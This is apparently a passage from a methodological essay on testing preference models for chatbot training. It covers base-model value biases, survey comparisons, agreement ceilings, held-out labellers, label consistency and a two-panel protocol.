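Li and colleagues suggest that gaps between groups arise because some regions supply more labellers than others. Their experiments don't test this, and a mismatch between a preference model and a survey can have other causes. The panel may have judged responses that all expressed the same values, or pooling the panel's judgements may have favoured a compromise that few people ranked first.

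A developer could narrow down the cause of a mismatch by asking the panel the survey questions. If 60% of the population and 60% of the panel agree with a statement, but the preference model's scores imply 80%, recruiting different people would not fix the mismatch.

Another possible cause is the language model that developers start from. It has already learned from far more text than any panel could label, and training on comparisons may leave much of that learning in place. A 2025 study used preference models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A preference model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one that the same developer built on Meta's Llama, using the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

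Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with ten leading preference models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", which concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

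The same split appeared in the underlying language models, including the versions trained only to predict text, so it existed before any preference training.

To rule out differences in the labels, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models was largest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference, compared with the 27,000 or so in PRISM.

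More labels didn't always remove the differences between preference models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. Another research team's Llama and Gemma models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

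The panel can't be the only source of a preference model's values, since identical labels produced different results in these experiments. The labels may still matter, though. Li and colleagues tested two preference models built on the same Mistral model with different preference data, and their gaps for location were 8.1 and 5.1 points. The base model probably matters most where the labels provide little information. For example, few ordinary comparisons require a choice between freedom and love, so training is unlikely to change much of what the model learned earlier about that choice. A developer could look for such areas by training two base models on the same labels and finding the questions on which they disagree.

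### Objections to the survey test

A preference model's scores for short options may not predict how it scores the long answers that people read. Suppose it scores "strongly support" above "strongly oppose" on gun control, but scores a balanced explanation above both. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards the balanced explanation, and the survey test would have measured a choice that seldom arises. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether multiple-choice results carry over to open-ended text. In their tests, models refused to answer only 1–2% of the time, even though developers encourage them to avoid taking sides.

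Some evidence suggests that short answers are informative. Christian and colleagues report that the 2025 study found the same broad patterns in responses of two and nine tokens (words or parts of words), though nine tokens is still far shorter than a typical chatbot answer. Li and colleagues measure agreement with people's choices between full responses, which is more direct evidence but requires new labels for any topic that existing datasets don't cover. An easier check would be to write a paragraph defending each survey option and see whether the preference model ranks the paragraphs in the same order as the options.

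Results may also change with the wording or layout of the question. Elle tested this on one question, about whether robots will take over the respondent's job. She varied how the prompt listed the options, their order and the amount of explanation, and found no significant change in how the models ranked the answers. She did not test the other 492 questions this way. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with different prompt formats and with the options in a different order, and their main results held. Repeating the whole analysis is better practice and requires only more computing time. People's answers depend on wording too, so some of the instability may come from the survey.

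A more basic objection is that a preference model shouldn't always match public opinion. Questions with a correct answer, such as those about medication doses, don't belong in the test, and where a group holds racist views, the developer may want a low score. Anthropic's consultation with Americans suggested that even on questions of value, the public may not want a chatbot to answer as they would.

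A perfect score of 1 can also be impossible. If 80% of one group and 20% of another agree with a statement, no single set of answers can have an average similarity above 0.7 with the two groups. A developer should compare a model's result with that maximum rather than with 1.

Santurkar and colleagues accept most of these points and describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding groups that a model represents badly, not a benchmark to optimise. Training a preference model on the survey answers would raise its similarity scores, but it might judge a long answer about abortion or immigration the same way as before.

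## Checking with new people, repeated questions and a second panel

A developer can also test a preference model on the kind of responses it will score, by collecting some extra labels. Three tests help to separate values that many people share from the quirks of one panel:

- *Held-out people.* The developer keeps some people's labels out of training and checks whether the model predicts them.
- *Repeated questions.* Labellers judge some comparisons twice, usually without noticing.
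- *A second panel.* The developer draws another panel independently, trains a second model on its labels and compares the two models.

### How high a score can go

Scores on these tests can look poor until we know what was possible. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people drawn at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Without information about who is judging, a model does best by always predicting A, which is right 70% of the time. A model that scores 62% on many comparisons like this one predicts people's choices slightly better than another person's choice would (58%), but it has only 12 of the 20 points available above guessing (50%). Comparing 62% with 100% makes the model look much worse than it is, while comparing it only with 58% suggests that there is nothing left to learn.

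Real comparisons don't all split 70–30, and the same average agreement between people can give different ceilings on a model's score. Average agreement of 58% gives a ceiling of 70% if every comparison splits 70–30, but only 58% if everyone agrees on 16% of the comparisons and the rest split evenly. In the second case, a score of 62% would be suspiciously high, and the developer should check whether test labels had leaked into training.

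To estimate the ceiling, a developer needs several people's labels on the same comparison. Using the share of labellers on the larger side gives too high a figure when few people judge. Three labellers always produce a majority, so comparisons that really split 50–50 would appear to have a ceiling of 75%. A safer method is to let half of the labellers pick the winner and count how often the other half agree. That estimate is slightly low, because a small group sometimes picks the less popular response.

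### Why to set aside people instead of labels

If a developer sets aside test labels at random, most labellers appear in both the training and test data, so learning their habits raises the model's test score. Suppose one labeller often asks about gardening and always picks the shorter answer. A model can learn that short answers win on gardening questions and then predict her test labels correctly, but it will be wrong about gardeners who want detail. Keeping all of her labels out of training prevents her habits from inflating the score. Barreto and colleagues split their synthetic people this way, and *CoVal* tested its rubrics on new participants.

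A model can learn such habits even without a labeller's ID number. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for which paid workers had written questions or sentences. BERT, a language model of the time, could often identify which of the most prolific workers had written a text from the text alone. The researchers then held the work of groups of five less prolific workers out of training and tested models on it. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy for each of the five groups tried was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

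The held-out workers might have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran another check with the most prolific workers. In two of the datasets, moving 10–30% of a worker's examples into training raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, which difficulty alone can't explain. These workers wrote the text as well as labelling it, so the effect is probably larger here than in most preference data. PRISM falls somewhere in between, because its participants wrote their own prompts.

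Similar shortcuts turn up in preference models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a preference model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with an English-language part of Community Alignment. They divided the data by person, so that 20 of the models trained on any given comparison and five did not. They then measured

memorisation = average probability given to the labeller's choice by models trained on it − average probability given by the other models

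The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which of them had written a response was one of the strongest influences on memorisation. The preference models learned to favour certain writing styles, then memorised the cases where a labeller had preferred a less popular style.

In the Community Alignment dataset, the models were much worse at predicting held-out people with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to bring in less educated labellers. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and conclude that the models had memorised a feature of how the dataset was built. But the less educated group and the second wave overlap almost completely, so the less educated labellers may instead have judged responses differently. Either explanation should worry a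 developer, because the model predicted these people well only after training on their labels.

The preference models had only about a billion parameters, though a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Each comparison was held out only five times, so the estimates are noisy. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the responses from some language models, which is a harder test than holding out people at random.

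If a model predicts held-out people about as well as it predicts new labels from its own panel, and both scores are near the ceiling, it has learned preferences that people outside the panel share. If it does much worse on the held-out people, it has probably learned from too few people or relied on shortcuts. Low scores on both are harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak to learn what the labels contain.

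### A bias the whole panel shares

When a preference model passes a test on held-out people, the result applies only to people like those on the panel. Held-out people from a skewed pool share its skew, so testing on them can't reveal it.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this. They give each labeller a bias towards an attribute such as length, which enters the Bradley–Terry formula in the same way as the wish for an appeal to faith did earlier. Suppose A is long, B is short, and they are otherwise equally good. A labeller with a bias of 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with a bias of 1.5 picks it 82% of the time. The percentages would be the same if long answers were better by 1 and the biases were 0 and 0.5. We can therefore tell from the labels that the second labeller favours length more, but not whether the preference they share is a bias or good judgement.

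To test how training affects a bias that labellers share, the researchers added signatures to responses, using names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 labellers who on average favoured some kinds of name. Before direct preference optimisation, a language model used the different kinds of name equally often. Afterwards, it used a favoured kind 96% of the time. The researchers' correction removed 81–95% of that shift. On a dataset with 227 real labellers, it removed about half of the increase in response length that ordinary training caused. But a developer has to name the attribute in advance and decide how often the trained model should show it. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision, which can't be made from the labels.

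### Asking the same person again

Repeating questions tests the labels before any model learns from them and shows whether people are wavering or firmly disagree with each other. In the 70–30 example, if everyone wavered equally, two answers from the same person would match 58% of the time, as often as answers from two strangers. If everyone had a firm preference, the same person's answers would always match. Many people are probably somewhere in between. Someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time gives matching answers 82% of the time, and even a perfect model of that person would predict only 90% of their choices.

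Ghafouri and colleagues describe three kinds of response that don't express a stable preference:

- *Non-attitudes.* The person has no preference but answers anyway. One PRISM participant scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.
- *Constructed preferences.* The person forms a view on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A participant gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
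- *Measurement artefacts.* Something goes wrong with the task. A participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

The examples come from 44 cases where a participant gave the same prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real preference that hadn't yet settled. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common unstable labels are.

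Besides repeating an item, researchers can reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or check whether someone takes a similar position on related items. One test of rewording used *PluriHarms* (2026), where people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, and *PluriHarms* used only English prompts and labellers based in the United States.

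If a panel passes, its labels are stable enough to learn from, though the panel may still be unrepresentative. If it fails, the developer should check the questions before blaming the people, because vague instructions can make anyone inconsistent.

### When filtering removes a minority

Ghafouri and colleagues report in both their abstract and main results that filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, but their appendix makes this figure harder to interpret. There, they repeatedly drew five labellers at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 17 flips are 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while all 28 are 18.6% of about 150. If the headline figure combines the two counts, keeping only the more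 consistent labellers changed about 11% of the verdicts.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

A more serious objection is that the filter may remove people with unusual opinions. The researchers compared how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. They didn't use repeated questions. Suppose most labellers rate every question about drugs at 90, but a fifth of the panel give 10 to questions about safe doses and 90 to requests for recipes. That fifth are making a real distinction, but they look less consistent than the others, and removing them would make the panel seem to agree more than it did.

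The results fit this objection. Less consistent labellers also tended to be more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable labels bias the average, but it also means their filter mostly removes the permissive side of a disagreement. Demographic traits and politics explained little of the inconsistency, so checking the age or race of the people removed would not reveal this loss. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they don't yet know whether filtering improves a preference model.

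The risk is greater when a method treats agreement as reliability. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has one true preference, estimate how often each labeller matches it, and give disputed comparisons less weight in training. If a fifth of the labellers consistently want the opposite of everyone else, the method will rate them unreliable and may count their votes for A as evidence for B. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary that isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the minority still loses influence.

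Repeating identical comparisons largely avoids this problem. Someone who holds an unpopular view and gives the same answer twice passes the test.

### Training on different people's labels

A second panel tests whether the choice of people affects the trained model. The closest large experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compares deliberately different groups. Its 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Germany, rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. According to the extended version of the paper, a language model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes when instructed to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

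Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about five percentage points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. The effects were statistically significant when pooled over the seven models, but all seven learned from the same participants. The main experiments also didn't compare two random halves of one group, which would have shown how far two panels can differ by chance.

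How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

The amount of data probably explains some of this. Participants disagreed about 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the responses. But averaging the ratings and using a single person's rating both leave one rating per response, and averaging reduced toxicity much more, so using everyone's opinion seems to help in itself. However, lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation, because a participant who found a response inoffensive might not want a model to avoid it.

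### A protocol for all three tests

A developer could run the three tests in one project:

1. Recruit 1,000 people by each of two routes, such as a survey company and a crowd platform. To avoid confusing tastes with topics, as PRISM can, give both groups comparisons from the same set, with at least ten people from each route on some of them.
2. Before training, set aside 200 people from each route. If recruitment happened in waves, hold out a whole wave in a separate test.
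3. Repeat about 5% of each person's comparisons, with at least 20 others in between, and reverse the order of the responses in some of them.
4. Estimate the ceiling from the comparisons that many people judged.
5. Divide each route's remaining 800 people at random into two panels of 400. Train three models on each panel, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the data.
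6. Test all 12 models on the held-out people from both routes. To find the margin of error, resample whole people instead of single labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with 15 to 20 repeats for each labeller whose consistency the developer wants to measure. That requires roughly 190 to 400 labels per person, whereas the median in PRISM is 19 comparisons. A developer with many people and few labels from each can measure the consistency of the whole panel, but shouldn't use the repeats to exclude individuals.

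To tell a panel difference from training randomness, the developer counts how often two models pick different responses in a fixed set of new comparisons. The results might look like this:

| Two models trained on | Different choices |
|---|---|
| the same panel, with different seeds | 6% |
| two panels from the same route | 11% |
| panels from different routes | 17% |

In this invented example, retraining alone changes 6% of choices. Drawing different people from the same pool adds five percentage points, and changing the recruitment route adds another six. If all three figures were about 6%, the choice of people would have made no detectable difference, although both routes could still miss the same part of the population. A large gap between the first two rows means 400 people are too few. A large gap between the last two means bigger panels from either route won't remove the difference,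 and the developer has to find out which route recruits people who better resemble the target population.

The two models will sometimes pick different responses even though each model scores those responses almost equally, so the developer should also compare the predicted shares. A change from 51% to 49% matters much less than one from 80% to 40%.

The gap between routes could be due to chance, since there are only two panels from each. To check, the developer can shuffle people between the routes, keeping each person's labels together, and repeat the training. If the real gap is larger than the gap in each of 19 shuffles, chance alone would produce that result only one time in 20. With 12 models per shuffle, this requires another 228 training runs, so it makes sense to do it with a small model first.
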